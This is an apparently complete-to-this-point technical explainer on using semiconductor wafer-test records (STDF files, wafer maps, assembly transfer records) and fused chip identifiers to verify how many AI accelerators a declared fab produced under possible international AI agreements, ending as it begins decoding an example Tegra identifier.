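# Wafer Test Records and Fused Chip Identifiers as Evidence of What a Fab Produced

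## From wafer to deployed chip, and what an inspector needs to know

Semiconductor factories, or fabs, make computer chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many copies of one circuit. The fab or a contractor tests every copy electrically while it is still on the wafer, and tests it again after packaging. These tests leave detailed records. On many advanced chips the manufacturer also programs a permanent number into the silicon, which often encodes the wafer the chip came from and its position there. Manufacturers do this for their own reasons, mainly to find defects, separate good chips from bad and deal with returns.

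Inspectors might also use test records and chip identifiers. Several proposals for international agreements on AI would limit or track AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large AI models. A government that signed such an agreement would want to know whether another country's fabs had made the number of accelerators they declared. The records and identifiers could help to answer that, but the party under inspection usually writes both.

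### The production sequence

Most accelerators are designed by one company and manufactured by another. The British government's Council for Science and Technology, in CST Advice on a Sovereign AI Chip Design Industry, puts the cost of a leading-edge design at $50–100 million and that of a fab at about $20 billion. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a fab that builds other companies' designs), makes nearly all of the most advanced ones.

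Production begins when the foundry releases a lot, a group of typically up to 25 wafers processed together under one lot number. Each wafer carries its own engraved mark. Over the next few months, the lot moves between machines that deposit, pattern and etch one layer after another, while the fab's software logs each step. The foundry then measures small test structures between the circuits. This wafer acceptance test shows whether the process ran properly, but it doesn't show whether any particular chip works.

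Each copy of the circuit on a wafer is called a die. A large accelerator die covers about 800 square millimetres, and a standard wafer, 300 millimetres across, fits roughly 60 whole dies. The manufacturer finds out which dies work during wafer sort, also called probe test. A machine lowers fine contacts onto each die, runs a test program and assigns the die to a bin, a category such as a passing grade or a type of failure. The wafer map records each die's bin by X and Y position, and the yield is the share of dies that pass.

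Whether a die passes depends on the test, though. According to the *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026), the number of defective data-center chips that escape manufacturing tests is at least ten times the industry's targets. A die may also fail a strict speed requirement and still compute correctly.

The tester programs the electronic chip identifier (ECID) at wafer sort, or sometimes only after packaging, using eFuses, on-chip elements that can be set once and not restored. After wafer sort, a saw or laser cuts the wafer into separate dies. This matters to an inspector because a die's position on the wafer is no longer visible. The loose dies are nearly identical, and little besides the ECID and the packaging firm's records connects one of them to its lot.

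The packaging firm picks out the passing dies and mounts each beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which other companies make. Some accelerators combine two or more large dies, so one finished chip can contain several identifiers, and there can be fewer chips than dies. The packaged chip then goes through final test, which determines its grade. A board maker solders it onto a board with its own serial number, and a server builder installs the board in a server that goes to a data center. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, write that some customers buy from the chip designer, some from server builders such as Dell, and others through distributors who sell to a scattered network of resellers.

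| Step | Record or number that arises | Who usually writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer start | Lot number, wafer count, wafer marks | Foundry |
| Fabrication | Machine logs, wafer acceptance data | Foundry |
| Wafer sort | Bin of every die, wafer map, often the fused identifier | Foundry or test contractor, using the designer's test program |
| Dicing and packaging | Pick records, scrap entries, package markings | Packaging firm, sometimes the foundry itself |
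| Final test | Second set of test results, final grade | Test contractor or packaging firm |
| Board assembly | Board serial number and label | Board or server builder |
| Sale and installation | Invoices, shipping papers, inventory logs | Sellers and data center operator |

### How a declared fab could hide chips

Much of the writing on AI agreements focuses on the risk of secret fabs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that AI chips are so hard to manufacture that nobody could build a fab for untraced "ghost chips" near the state of the art. That is probably right, but a country that already has a declared fab would not need to build another. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, lists secret production inside declared fabs as one way to break an agreement. Iraq set a worrying nuclear precedent by running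 its secret weapons program in buildings next to facilities it had declared to international inspectors.

A lot of 25 wafers with 60 dies each has 1,500 dies. At a yield of 70%, 1,050 of them are good (the yield is invented, because foundries keep real yields confidential). A lot is "declared" if the fab reports it to inspectors, along with its product, wafer count and output. The fab can still keep back chips from a declared lot in several ways.

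A fab could process 25 wafers and declare 24, which leaves about 42 good dies undeclared. It could also declare every wafer but report a yield of 65% instead of 70%, which hides 75 good dies per lot without changing the wafer count. Or it could report the test results honestly but keep the 450 failed dies it recorded as scrap. Some would be useless, but others might work at a lower speed or with a faulty section switched off.

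These numbers are small, but so are the thresholds in some proposals. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators. An H100 contains one large die, so a single hidden wafer would yield enough dies for two such clusters. A cluster that size poses little threat, since by the draft's estimate 16 H100s would need two years to complete a training run of the size it prohibits.

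*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a more serious case, in which a state splits a 100,000-chip training run across 20 sites of 5,000 chips each. To fill one of those sites, the fab in the example would have to hide about 120 wafers or under-report the yield of 67 lots by five percentage points. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. One site's 5,000 chips are about one in four thousand of those, so an audit of world output that was accurate to one percent would miss them.

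Hidden dies are useless without memory and a package. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, and that TSMC dominates advanced packaging. A cheating fab would therefore need undeclared memory and a packaging line that would accept undeclared dies. This makes cheating harder, though less so where one company both fabricates and packages the chips.

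An inspector who wanted to catch any of this would start by checking whether the records match the declared lots, with wafers, dies, test results, shipments and scrap all adding up. A good match is reassuring only about the lots the fab chose to declare, so the inspector would also want to trace chips in use back to their origin. Suppose a deployed chip's fused number points to a particular die on wafer 7 of a declared lot, and the fab's records list that die as scrap. The inspector has then found either a diverted chip or a bad record. But someone could have copied the number from a legitimate chip or programmed a false one from the start, so the inspector would also need to check whether the identifier is true.

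### What existing proposals ask for

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six call for tracking chip production and three for inspecting fabs. Few come close to the level of detail of individual dies.

Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues names the stages most fully. Monitoring would "start with fabrication" and cover memory, logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly, and production would halt at any plant where tracking was not feasible. The draft leaves how inspectors would monitor a test floor, and which records they would see, to an annex that has not been written. Article V would set up a register of chips in large clusters, with serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available". It would also count defective AI chips as functional until the agreement's technical body certifies their destruction. The draft does not make clear whether an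 unpackaged die that fails wafer sort is a "chip" in this sense. If it is, inspectors would have to oversee the destruction of 450 dies from every lot in the example above.

Scher and Thiergart propose a registry of production facilities, chain-of-custody documents for components along the supply chain, and fab inspections that include inventory audits, cameras and employee interviews. They rate the inspections as highly feasible within a year. They also propose that inspectors check unique chip identifiers at data centers. They say there are many possible approaches to production tracking and leave the details to future work, so they don't explain how to link an identifier read in a data center to a die on a wafer.

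Other proposals focus on the plant as a whole. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that fabs report production volumes, specifications and sales to an international registry. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspections to enforce a maximum number of chips or a list of authorised designs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes inspections of a sample of chips, perhaps midway through production, but mainly to check whether they contain the required control mechanisms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* does call for a unique physical identifier on each chip, but leaves open how to add one cheaply. Fused identifiers partly answer this question, since many manufacturers already program them.

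*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Oxford on hardware security, finds that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips, along with neutral third-party verifiers and ways of sharing data that preserve privacy. The abstract covers hardware integrity, not whether chips are counted honestly, and doesn't mention die-level records, but the idea of a neutral verifier also applies to counting. A foundry that would never show its yields to a rival government might show them to a neutral body, or let that body run agreed checks without seeing the raw data.

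Watching a fab's exits instead of examining its records would help inspectors count wafers but would not show how many of the dies on them work. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any vehicle leaving a former missile plant if it was large enough to carry such a missile. Scher and colleagues cite this precedent but concede that chips are harder to monitor because their appearance reveals little about what they do. Chips are also much smaller. One person can carry a wafer with 60 accelerator dies, and the same fab may be sending out wafers of phone chips all day.

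Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic. They expect tracking from fabrication onward, combined with controls on transfers and fabs, to be enough today because so few plants are involved and governments could, in the worst case, halt production. But having few plants means fewer places to inspect without reducing the number of dies, and tracking every chip from fabrication depends on an honest first count.

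### Written and measured evidence

The inspected party chooses what goes into written evidence, such as test files, scrap logs and shipping papers. Measured evidence comes from physical objects that the inspector examines with equipment the inspector trusts, for example by counting wafers or retesting a die.

An inspector who reads a server's label is still relying on what somebody wrote, and a recent smuggling case shows how easily that can pass for a physical check. US prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro shipped AI servers to China and filled a warehouse with dummies in their place. According to Fortune (2026), cameras recorded two people using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and reapply them to the dummies, which allegedly fooled a US Commerce Department audit. Avellar and Grunewald, who rate document checks as weak and on-site inspections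 as strong, conclude that inspectors should physically probe equipment to see whether it works and examine labels for tampering. They also note that inspectors can only confirm that the right chips are present if they have a record of which chips should be there, so measurement cannot entirely replace records.

A fused identifier falls between the two. An inspector can read it electrically, and nobody can peel it off. The reading is good evidence of which number the chip returns, but much weaker evidence that the chip came from the lot that number identifies, because the manufacturer programmed the number. Chips that help verify their own compliance have the same weakness, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists untrusted suppliers among that approach's severe security problems.

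Written records are somewhat stronger evidence when separate companies hold copies. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Secure Data Sharing Becoming Critical For Chip Manufacturing*, chip designers typically want fine-grained test data from their foundries, and foundries may share wafer acceptance data for each wafer, though how much they share depends on the contract. A fab that falsified its yield would then have to deceive its customer or secure its cooperation. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) treats cooperation among adversaries as a distinct threat, and Scher and Thiergart assume states that would spend billions of dollars to evade verification. Such a state could pressure a designer, a foundry and a test house within its borders together, so a copy held by a foreign customer is better evidence. The industry also has its own reasons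 to want outside confirmation. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026), an account of a talk by Prabhu Jayanna of the chip designer AMD, presents outside audits as a way to make a device's recorded history more than the manufacturer's own assertion.

Even a record that only the fab holds can be useful if it is specific enough to check. Scher and Thiergart say verification should make it "difficult to lie without getting caught", and a wafer map contains a separate claim about every die. In the lot with the understated yield, the fab declares 525 failures, of which 75, one in seven, are really good dies. If the inspector picks 20 of the declared failures at random and retests them on trusted equipment, the chance of drawing at least one good die is 1 − (6/7)^20, or about 95%. One disagreement would not prove much, since a borderline die can fail one day and pass the next, but several would be hard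 to explain. The inspector has to choose the dies while they still exist, and the fab must not be able to rewrite the map once it knows the choice. An agreement could prevent rewriting by requiring the fab to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its records, called a commitment, before the inspector chooses. The fingerprint exposes later changes without revealing the data. If the fab has already diverted the good dies, it will be unable to produce some of the ones the inspector asks for.

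## What wafer sort and final test record

A wafer map combines data from two machines. A prober holds the wafer, moves it from die to die, and supplies each die's position. A tester sends signals into each die, measures the response, and supplies the result. Either machine can make errors, and anyone with access to the map file can change it afterwards.

### A wafer-sort run

An operator loads a cassette of wafers, enters or scans the lot number, and picks the test program for that product. The prober takes out the first wafer and measures its exact position and orientation. On the research machine described in Arizona State University's *Electroglas 2001x Probe System*, a vision system does this by finding alignment keys, small marks on the wafer's surface. Production probers do much the same. The wafer then warms or cools to the test temperature, which can be anywhere between −60 and +150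 °C, according to the trade site AnySilicon.

A probe card sits above the wafer. It is a board with fine contacts that match the pads or solder bumps of one die, and the prober raises the wafer until the die touches them. Because an accelerator draws a lot of current, its probe card may use thicker probes for power and ground than for signals. Slides from NCCAVS (2022), a chapter of the American Vacuum Society, show this design.

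The tester now runs the test program, a fixed sequence of measurements with a limit for each. A typical program first checks that the probes are making contact, then tests for short circuits and leakage, exercises the logic and memory, and finally measures speed. Many programs stop at the first failure because tester time is expensive. The tester may also program the die's identifier during the sequence. The program then assigns the die to a bin, and the prober moves to the next die.

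IEEE (2008) collected examples of the code that assigns dies to bins. In one, a die that fails the contact test goes to a failing bin, and a die that reaches the end goes to bin 1, the passing bin. The code also specifies, for each outcome, whether to probe the die again. In another example, the prober does this by lowering the wafer and raising it again. Second attempts are routine. Worn needles make poor contact and cause good dies to fail, as AnySilicon notes, so a failure may be caused by the probe card.

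After the last die, the tester or the prober's software writes the wafer map and the next wafer comes out of the cassette.

Not every product goes through a thorough wafer sort. AnySilicon describes the choice as a financial one that depends on yield, volume and the cost of packaging. Sorting is clearly worthwhile for accelerators, because packaging a bad die would waste several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so an inspector should be suspicious of a fab that says it has no sort data for them. The memory makers have die-level data too. According to the NCCAVS slides, they add pads to their dies just for testing, which lets them probe a whole wafer in one touchdown at about a hundredth of the cost of probing dies one at a time.

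### Final test, burn-in and system-level test

Once the chip is in its package, a handler replaces the prober. It lifts each chip from a tray, presses it into a socket wired to the tester, and brings it to the test temperature. The tester runs another program, which can now check the links between the processor and its memory. The handler then sorts the chip into an output tray by bin.

Some manufacturers add burn-in, in which they run chips hot and at raised voltage for hours so that weak ones fail before they ship. Some also add system-level test, in which they run real software on the chip in a board much like the one it will be sold on. System-level test can take far longer than an ordinary test, and its results often go into the company's own logs rather than standard test files. An inspector who asked only for standard files could miss a whole stage of testing and the number of chips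 that went through it.

Final-test files have no wafer coordinates, and packaging firms often combine dies from several wafers under a new lot number. Linking a result to a wafer therefore requires the fused identifier or the packaging firm's records.

### Inside a test file

Most testers can write their results in the Standard Test Data Format (STDF). The tester maker Teradyne created the format and licensed it free of charge to the industry association SEMI in 2010 (Electronic Design, *Teradyne Grants SEMI License to the Standard Test Data Format*, 2010). But test operations around the world use many different data formats, according to SEMI (2021), so an agreement would have to name one or accept several.

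An STDF file is a stream of short binary records that the tester can write as it works. According to an introduction to the format in Semiconductor Engineering, even a partial file can be usable, and missing records are among the most common problems with STDF data. A gap alone is therefore weak evidence of cheating.

The descriptions of the main records below come from *Standard Test Data Format (STDF) V4* (2007), except that of the parametric record, which comes from a field-by-field list on Docs.rs, a software documentation site.

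| Record | How often | What it always holds | What the writer may leave blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master information (MIR) | Once per file | Lot, part type, test program name, tester type, start time | Program revision, operator, temperature, tester serial number, test site |
| Wafer results (WRR) | Once per wafer | Finish time, number of parts tested | Wafer ID, number good, number retested |
| Part results (PRR) | Once per test of a die or chip | Bin, number of tests run, pass/fail flag | X and Y, part ID, test time, fused identifier |
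| Parametric test (PTR) | Once per measurement | Test number, result | Limits, units |
| Test synopsis (TSR) | Once per type of test | Test number | How often the test ran and how often it failed |

Whole records are optional, as are the many items in the right-hand column. The 2007 specification requires only five record types, which cover the file's version, the lot and the overall part counts. A fab could hand over a file that has no wafer or die records and still complies with the standard. Inspectors would need to write their own list of compulsory fields into the agreement.

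Other fields contain whatever somebody chose to enter. The specification describes the lot number as "customer specified". The test temperature is free text, so "HOT" is a valid entry. *Customizing STDF PRR Field Values (TSM)* (2026), from the test-equipment maker NI, explains that in NI's software the program that drives the prober or handler can set a die's coordinates and part ID, and the test program can overwrite the part ID. If nobody sets a part ID, the software numbers the parts in order, so a part ID of 23 may mean only that the part was the 23rd on the tester.

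Wafer numbers can have the same weakness. One of the IEEE examples sets the wafer ID by adding one for each wafer. If a fab using such a program processes 25 wafers but puts only 24 through the declared run, the file will list wafers 1 to 24 with no gap. If the prober had read the marks engraved on the wafers, one number would be missing, so an inspector should find out which method the test floor uses.

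Bin numbers, too, can't be interpreted without their definitions. Bin 1 is the passing bin in the IEEE example, but the tester maker Roos Instruments numbers its standard pass category 0 and its standard fail category 1. STDF has separate fields for the "hard" bin, which usually determines where the handler physically puts a part, and the "soft" bin, which gives the reason in more detail. The two bins can be numbered differently.

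The parametric records deserve attention because they hold the measurements themselves. A fab that wanted to understate its yield could tighten a limit, for example by failing every die that draws more than 9 amps at idle when the usual limit is 12. This would lower the yield without forging any data. An inspector who had only the bins would see a bad lot, but one who had the raw measurements could regrade the dies against the usual limit and find the good ones. If testing stopped at a die's first failure, however, the records have no results for its later tests.

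### Reading an excerpt

The excerpt below is invented and simplified, with words replacing the binary codes. It covers one wafer of 60 dies and shows a single die that was tested twice.

```
MIR  LOT_ID=K7R2041   PART_TYP=ACC-A   JOB_NAM=acc_sort   JOB_REV=3.2
     MODE_COD=P       NODE_NAM=TST14   OPER_NAM=jl        START_T=13:02
WIR  WAFER_ID=K7R2041-07   START_T=13:02
 ...
PTR  TEST_NUM=100    contact_res    RESULT=4.7   HI_LIMIT=2.0    ohm
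PRR  X=3  Y=5  PART_ID=23  HARD_BIN=5  TEST_T=310    fail
 ...
PTR  TEST_NUM=100    contact_res    RESULT=1.1   HI_LIMIT=2.0    ohm
PTR  TEST_NUM=1204   idle_current   RESULT=9.8   HI_LIMIT=12.0   A
PRR  X=3  Y=5  PART_ID=23  HARD_BIN=1  TEST_T=41200  pass, supersedes
 ...
WRR  WAFER_ID=K7R2041-07   PART_CNT=60   RTST_CNT=4   GOOD_CNT=42
     FINISH_T=13:38
TSR  TEST_NUM=100    EXEC_CNT=64    FAIL_CNT=5
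```

An inspector would start with the master record and check that lot K7R2041 is a declared lot, that ACC-A is the product the fab declared for it, and that revision 3.2 of the test program is the one on file. The mode code P stands for production, and STDF has other codes for engineering and development runs. An inspector should ask for those files too, because a working die is just as useful if the fab tested it in engineering mode.

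The next die, at X = 3, Y = 5, was tested twice. On the first try, its contact resistance was 4.7 ohms against a limit of 2.0, and the program stopped after 310 milliseconds. On the second try, the resistance was 1.1 ohms, and the die passed every test in 41.2 seconds. The first failure looks like the result of a dirty or badly seated probe rather than a bad die. The "supersedes" flag marks the first result as one that any software reading the file should ignore.

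The times are also consistent. If the tester handles one die at a time, 42 passing dies at about 41 seconds each take 29 minutes. The wafer took 36 minutes, which leaves a reasonable seven minutes for testing the failing dies and moving between dies.

### Why the counts differ

The wafer record in the excerpt lists 60 parts tested, while the synopsis lists 64 runs of the contact test. These totals are consistent because the tester tested four dies twice. NI's *Standard Test Data Format (STDF) Log (TSM)* (2026) explains how the company's own software counts retests. The file keeps detailed records of every run, but the wafer, part-count and bin summaries include only the last result for each part. The test synopsis counts every run. Other vendors may count differently, so an inspector would need to know the rule for each tester.

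Counting the part records in this file would give 64 dies instead of 60, because retests add records. Over a lot of 25 such wafers, the count would be 1,600 instead of 1,500, and an inspector who did not know about retests could accuse an honest fab of hiding 100 dies.

Retests also make it easy for a dishonest fab to understate its yield. Suppose three of the four retested dies passed the second time. The wafer's count of good dies would rise from 39 (a 65% yield) to 42 (70%). A fab that reported only the first pass would hide three good dies per wafer, or 75 per lot, even though every measurement in its declared file was genuine.

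How hard it is to hide retest results depends on how the fab organises its retests. If they are in the same file as the first tests, someone has to delete the second set of records, lower the count of good dies, and remember to correct the synopsis from 64 runs to 60. If the fab retests its failures later as a separate job, the results go into a second file, which the fab only needs to withhold. The master record has a field for whether the lot is a retest, but the operator can leave it blank, and the field in the first file wouldn't show a retest that hadn't happened yet.

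An inspector's best defence is to check records outside the file. The tester's job log or maintenance counters may show the time spent on those retests. The packaging firm would also have received 42 good dies from that wafer, unless the fab diverted the extra three before shipping.

The STDF file format offers little protection against tampering. It has an optional audit trail record with fields for the time of a modification and the command that made it, according to Docs.rs' *rust-stdf 0.3.1*. Properly written software fills in this record, but someone altering a file to deceive an inspector would leave it out, and STDF has no built-in signature that would reveal the change.

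### Following a die into its package

Manufacturers used to mark bad dies with a drop of ink during testing, and the assembly line picked the unmarked ones. The patent *Die sorter* reports that machines often misread the marks, so the counts at sort and assembly disagreed. Today the assembly line uses a digital map instead.

Before cutting, the wafer goes onto sticky tape stretched across a frame. The cuts can make the engraved wafer number unreadable, which is why STDF has a field for the frame's ID. A pick-and-place machine then loads the map for that frame and moves each passing die to a new location, such as a tray or a package substrate.

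SEMI E142, the industry's standard for substrate mapping, covers these hand-offs. A substrate here is anything that holds dies in known positions, including wafers, frames, strips and trays. According to PDF Solutions' *SEMI E142*, a map stores data for each location on the substrate. The standard also has a transfer record that gives the X and Y coordinates a die came from (FX and FY) and those it went to (TX and TY). If the line logs every transfer, anyone can trace a packaged chip back through the trays and frames to its original position on the wafer without reading its fuses.

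Huntley, in *Single Device Traceability in Assembly without ECID*, expects this kind of tracking to become mandatory for a wide range of products, including cheap consumer ones. Huntley works for PDF Solutions, which sells software for this purpose, so the forecast may be optimistic. Inspectors can use the method to check a chip's fused identifier because it doesn't rely on that identifier. If the identifier points to wafer 7 and the transfer records point to wafer 12, at least one of them is wrong.

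Semiconductor Engineering's *Extreme Ancestry* (2022) describes how the chain of transfers can break each time the material changes form, for instance from wafer to tape or from tray to circuit board, if nobody documents the labels going in and coming out.

A more basic problem is that the test floor and the assembly line may use different coordinates for the same die. Sun (2026), in *Major Revision Underway for SEMI E142*, writes that the coordinates in wafer test data depend on the prober and its recipe (its settings for that product) and probably don't match the E142 system. Assembly machines use only the E142 system. One machine might count from the lower left corner and the other from the upper left, or one might start at 0 and the other at 1.

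Mismatched coordinates could seriously mislead an inspection. For the wafer with 42 good dies out of 60, an inspector might lay the assembly line's list of 42 picked dies over the test map with one axis reversed. If failures are scattered at random, only about 29 of the picks will land on passing dies, and the other 13 will look like failed dies that someone packaged in secret. A cheating fab could also blame a real discrepancy on a coordinate mismatch.

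An inspector can find the right conversion by trying the few possible ways to flip, rotate and shift the wafer map. If the records are genuine, the correct one puts all 42 picks on passing dies, which would almost never happen by chance. The same conversion should then work for every wafer that went through that prober with that recipe. A fab that needed a new conversion for each wafer would have to explain why.

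An industry proposal, Document 7381, would standardise the conversion by adding a specification to E142 for translating other wafer coordinates into the standard's own and back. SEMI's *Standards New Activity Report Form (SNARF)* (2025) set October 2025 as the target for approval, but the work ran late. In May 2026 SEMI (2026) authorised a ballot to run from 19 August to 18 September, and the responsible committee planned to decide on the result at its meeting on 14 October. As of early December, SEMI does not appear to have published the outcome. Even if the committee approved the ballot, a global SEMI committee would still have to review it, and that committee occasionally rejects ballots on procedural grounds, according to PDF Solutions' *North America Information & Control Committee Spring 2026 Update* (2026). Inspectors need not wait for the specification, since they could require each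 fab to declare its conversions before they examine any maps.

### Who holds the data

When a chip designer, a foundry and an outside packaging firm share the work, each holds a different part of the record. The exact split depends on their contracts, but a common arrangement looks like this.

| Company | What it usually holds | What it may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Wafer starts, machine logs, wafer acceptance data, sort results if it does the testing | Final-test results |
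| Chip designer | Test programs and limits, sort and final-test files from its contractors | Wafers the foundry never reported |
| Test contractor | Raw test files, tester and prober logs | How many wafers the foundry started |
| Packaging firm | Maps of incoming wafers, transfer records, scrap counts | Dies that never arrived |

The right-hand column shows why an inspector would want data from all of them. The designer's file can show that a foundry understated its yield, but the designer can't know about a 25th wafer that the foundry never mentioned. The foundry's machine logs would be a better place to look for that wafer. If a single company designs, makes and packages the chips, the same data exists, but there may be no copy outside the company.

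The value of a second copy also depends on how it was made. If a test contractor emails its file to the designer, the designer can use that copy to detect later changes to the contractor's file, but if the file was false when it was sent, both copies are false. The packaging firm's transfer records are stronger evidence because different people, using different machines, produced them from the dies themselves. To hide the three retested dies in the example, a fab would have to make the sort file, the map it sent to the packaging firm and the packaging firm's own pick count all agree on 39, and do the same for every wafer.

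A shared ledger could make copies harder to change. In September 2025 SEMI published T26, a standard it describes as a secure and decentralised traceability system that everyone in the electronics supply chain can share (SEMI, 2025). Like a commitment, such a ledger fixes what each company entered and when, but it doesn't ensure that the first entry is true. It would be most useful to an inspector if companies had to make their entries within hours of the test.

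How long each company keeps its data is much less clear. STDF defines what goes into a file but not how long to keep it, and there seems to be no common rule across the industry. Retention depends on contracts and company policy, so a foundry might delete raw measurements while its customer still has them, or the reverse. A company could also keep the summaries and delete the part records, leaving inspectors with the final counts but no way to see the retests behind them.

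Raw test files cost too little to store to justify deleting them. If a program makes 10,000 measurements on each die and each measurement takes about 30 bytes, a lot of 1,500 dies produces around 450 megabytes. The number and size of the measurements are guesses, and detailed records of logic failures would add more. At that rate, the measurements from a thousand lots would fit on an ordinary hard drive. An agreement could therefore reasonably require every company in the chain to keep its raw files for as long as the chips might be in use, since an inspector may find a chip in a data center years after the fab tested it.

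## How an identifier is fused into a die and what it says

An inspector who finds a chip in a data center needs to pick its test records out of millions. On many chips the best way to do this is with the ECID, the identifier fused into the die, which survives even if every company in the supply chain deletes its logs. But software often changes the form of the number before anyone sees it.

### How a fuse stores a bit

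An eFuse stores a bit as the electrical resistance of a tiny strip. Kothandaraman, Iyer and Iyer (2002) introduced the design in *Electrically Programmable Fuse (eFUSE) Using Electromigration in Silicides*. Their strip was made of polysilicon, which was then the usual material for transistor gates, topped with a thin layer of cobalt silicide, which conducts well. It was just over a micrometre long and had a resistance of about 120 ohms.

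A transistor programs the fuse by driving about 10 milliamps through the strip for 200 microseconds. The strip heats to roughly 850 °C, and the flow of electrons pushes cobalt atoms towards one end. Chip designers normally try to prevent this effect, called electromigration, because it wears out wiring. In the fuse, it leaves a stretch with almost no cobalt, which raises the resistance to several million ohms. A sensing circuit can easily tell a programmed fuse (a 1) from an untouched one (a 0).

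No circuit on the chip can move the atoms back. Kothandaraman and colleagues add that a programmed fuse's high resistance keeps the reading current too small to undo the programming. A 1 therefore can't return to 0, although a 0 can still become a 1 unless the chip locks its fuses.

Accelerators use a later kind of fuse. According to Design & Reuse's *A Look at Metal eFuses*, manufacturers lost polysilicon as their usual fuse material when they switched to metal gates, so Intel and TSMC had to develop new fuse structures. Intel's first appeared in a processor from about 2009.

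Some chips use antifuses instead of eFuses. An antifuse starts as an insulator, usually a very thin layer of oxide, and a high voltage punches a conducting path through it. This change is as permanent as blowing an eFuse, but harder to see. Kothandaraman and colleagues could see the depleted part of a programmed eFuse under an electron microscope. Law reports in *Sidense and Intellitech collaborate on electronic chip IDs* that Sidense, which sells antifuse memory, advertises that its bits have no physically detectable state.

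A visible bit has some value to an inspector because a laboratory could open a package, strip the die down to its fuses and read them by eye, without trusting any circuit or software on the chip. This would destroy the chip and take a lot of work, so it only makes sense for a handful of suspicious chips.

### Who chooses the number, and when

The chip's designer decides how many fuses the identifier gets and what each group means. The tester writes the values, normally during wafer sort. Semiconductor Engineering's *Fingerprinting Chips For Traceability* quotes an engineer at Onto Innovation, an inspection-equipment maker, who says an ECID contains the lot, wafer number, X and Y position, and test program used.

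The test program takes these values from the same sources as the values in the test file. It packs them into a string of bits, pulses each fuse that should be a 1, and can then read the fuses back to check them.

No circuit on a die can sense which wafer it is on or where, so the die provides no independent check on the wafer number and position written to its fuses. If a counter assigns the wafer numbers, a missing wafer leaves no gap in the test file, and dies on later wafers have the same wrong wafer numbers in their fuses as in the file. An identifier that matches the test file may therefore show only that one program wrote both.

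Fusing an identifier takes too little time to show up in a die's test time. Even if all 64 bits needed a 200-microsecond pulse, one after another, fusing would take about 13 milliseconds, compared with 41 seconds of testing for the passing die in the earlier excerpt. *A Compact eFUSE Programmable Array Memory for SOI CMOS* (2007) describes a later design that needs only 20 microseconds per pulse. An inspector who wants to know whether the tester fused a die should ask for the value the tester read back, which the part record in an STDF file can hold.

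The order of the steps in the program matters more, because many programs stop at the first failure. If fusing comes last, the failed dies never get an identifier. In the example lot, up to 450 dies would then go to scrap blank, and anyone who later recovered a usable one could fuse any number into it. If fusing comes straight after the contact test, nearly every die has a number before anyone knows whether it works. An agreement could require that order. A few dies with short circuits or broken fuse circuits would still be blank, and the fab would have to account for them separately.

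Whether someone can fuse a blank die after it leaves the wafer depends on the product, so inspectors would need to find out for each product. An IEEE overview says that manufacturers can program eFuses after dicing and packaging. A blog post on Design & Reuse, which favours antifuses, says that most eFuses can only be programmed on the wafer because they need a carefully controlled power supply. Both can be true, because a designer who wants to fuse packaged chips can build that supply into the chip.

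### Reading the fuses, and what IEEE 1149.1-2013 covers

When a chip starts up, its circuits typically read the fuses and copy their values into registers, small memories that other circuits can read. Software running on the chip or a tester connected to its pins can then read those registers.

The identifier is usually read through the pins of JTAG, a test port that most complex chips have had since the 1990s. The 1149.1-2013 edition of the standard that defines the port (IEEE, 2013) was the first to include an instruction called ECIDCODE and a register for the identifier. The older IDCODE instruction returns only the manufacturer, part number and version, which are the same for every chip of a given model.

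To read the identifier, the inspector's equipment shifts the code for the ECIDCODE instruction into the chip through the data-in pin. The chip then connects its ECID register to the data-out pin, and the equipment clocks out the value one bit at a time. The tools for this cost less than $250, according to an IEEE-USA InSight article published when the standard launched.

The bits mean little without a description of the register. Law writes that the standard fixes only the general format. The clause on the register's design takes up one of the standard's more than 400 pages, which leaves little room for a detailed layout. The standard does provide one language in which the maker can name each field and another for listing the steps to read or program the register. An agreement should therefore require makers to provide their description files with their lot lists.

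The maker also decides whether to include the register, since both it and the instruction are optional, and can add fields such as speed and temperature grade. According to Law, the design firm Intellitech offers a register with fields for the vendor, fab, wafer, die number, position, grade and pass/fail result. The pass/fail field would be especially useful to inspectors, because a supposedly scrapped die found running in a server might still be marked as a failure. But a fab planning to divert the die would presumably mark it as a pass or leave the field blank.

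Intellitech's design can also store a SHA-256 hash, a fixed-length value calculated from the other fields. If someone later changes one of the bits, the hash no longer matches the fields. But a manufacturer that fuses a false lot number can also calculate a hash that matches it.

C.J. Clark, who chaired the group that wrote the standard and runs Intellitech, predicted in IEEE-USA InSight that most digital chips would have such identifiers, with grading information, within five years of the standard gaining a foothold. This was too optimistic. In an overview of the revision, an engineer at the test-tool company ASSET InterTech says the new features are only starting to reach the market and asks why adoption has taken so long.

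IEEE has listed the 2013 edition as inactive since March 2024, an administrative status for standards that go ten years without a revision. A working group is preparing a new version. Adoption has been slow, but chips can have identifiers without following the standard. Manufacturers were fusing them before 2013, and many still use their own registers and instructions to read them.

### Decoding one identifier

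Nvidia's older Tegra chips, designed for phones, tablets and other small devices, have an identifier whose layout is public in the source code of U-Boot, a free program that starts up many such devices. The code builds a 64-bit number from seven fields. The number below is invented but follows that layout.

```
0x500E4E6033440C04
```

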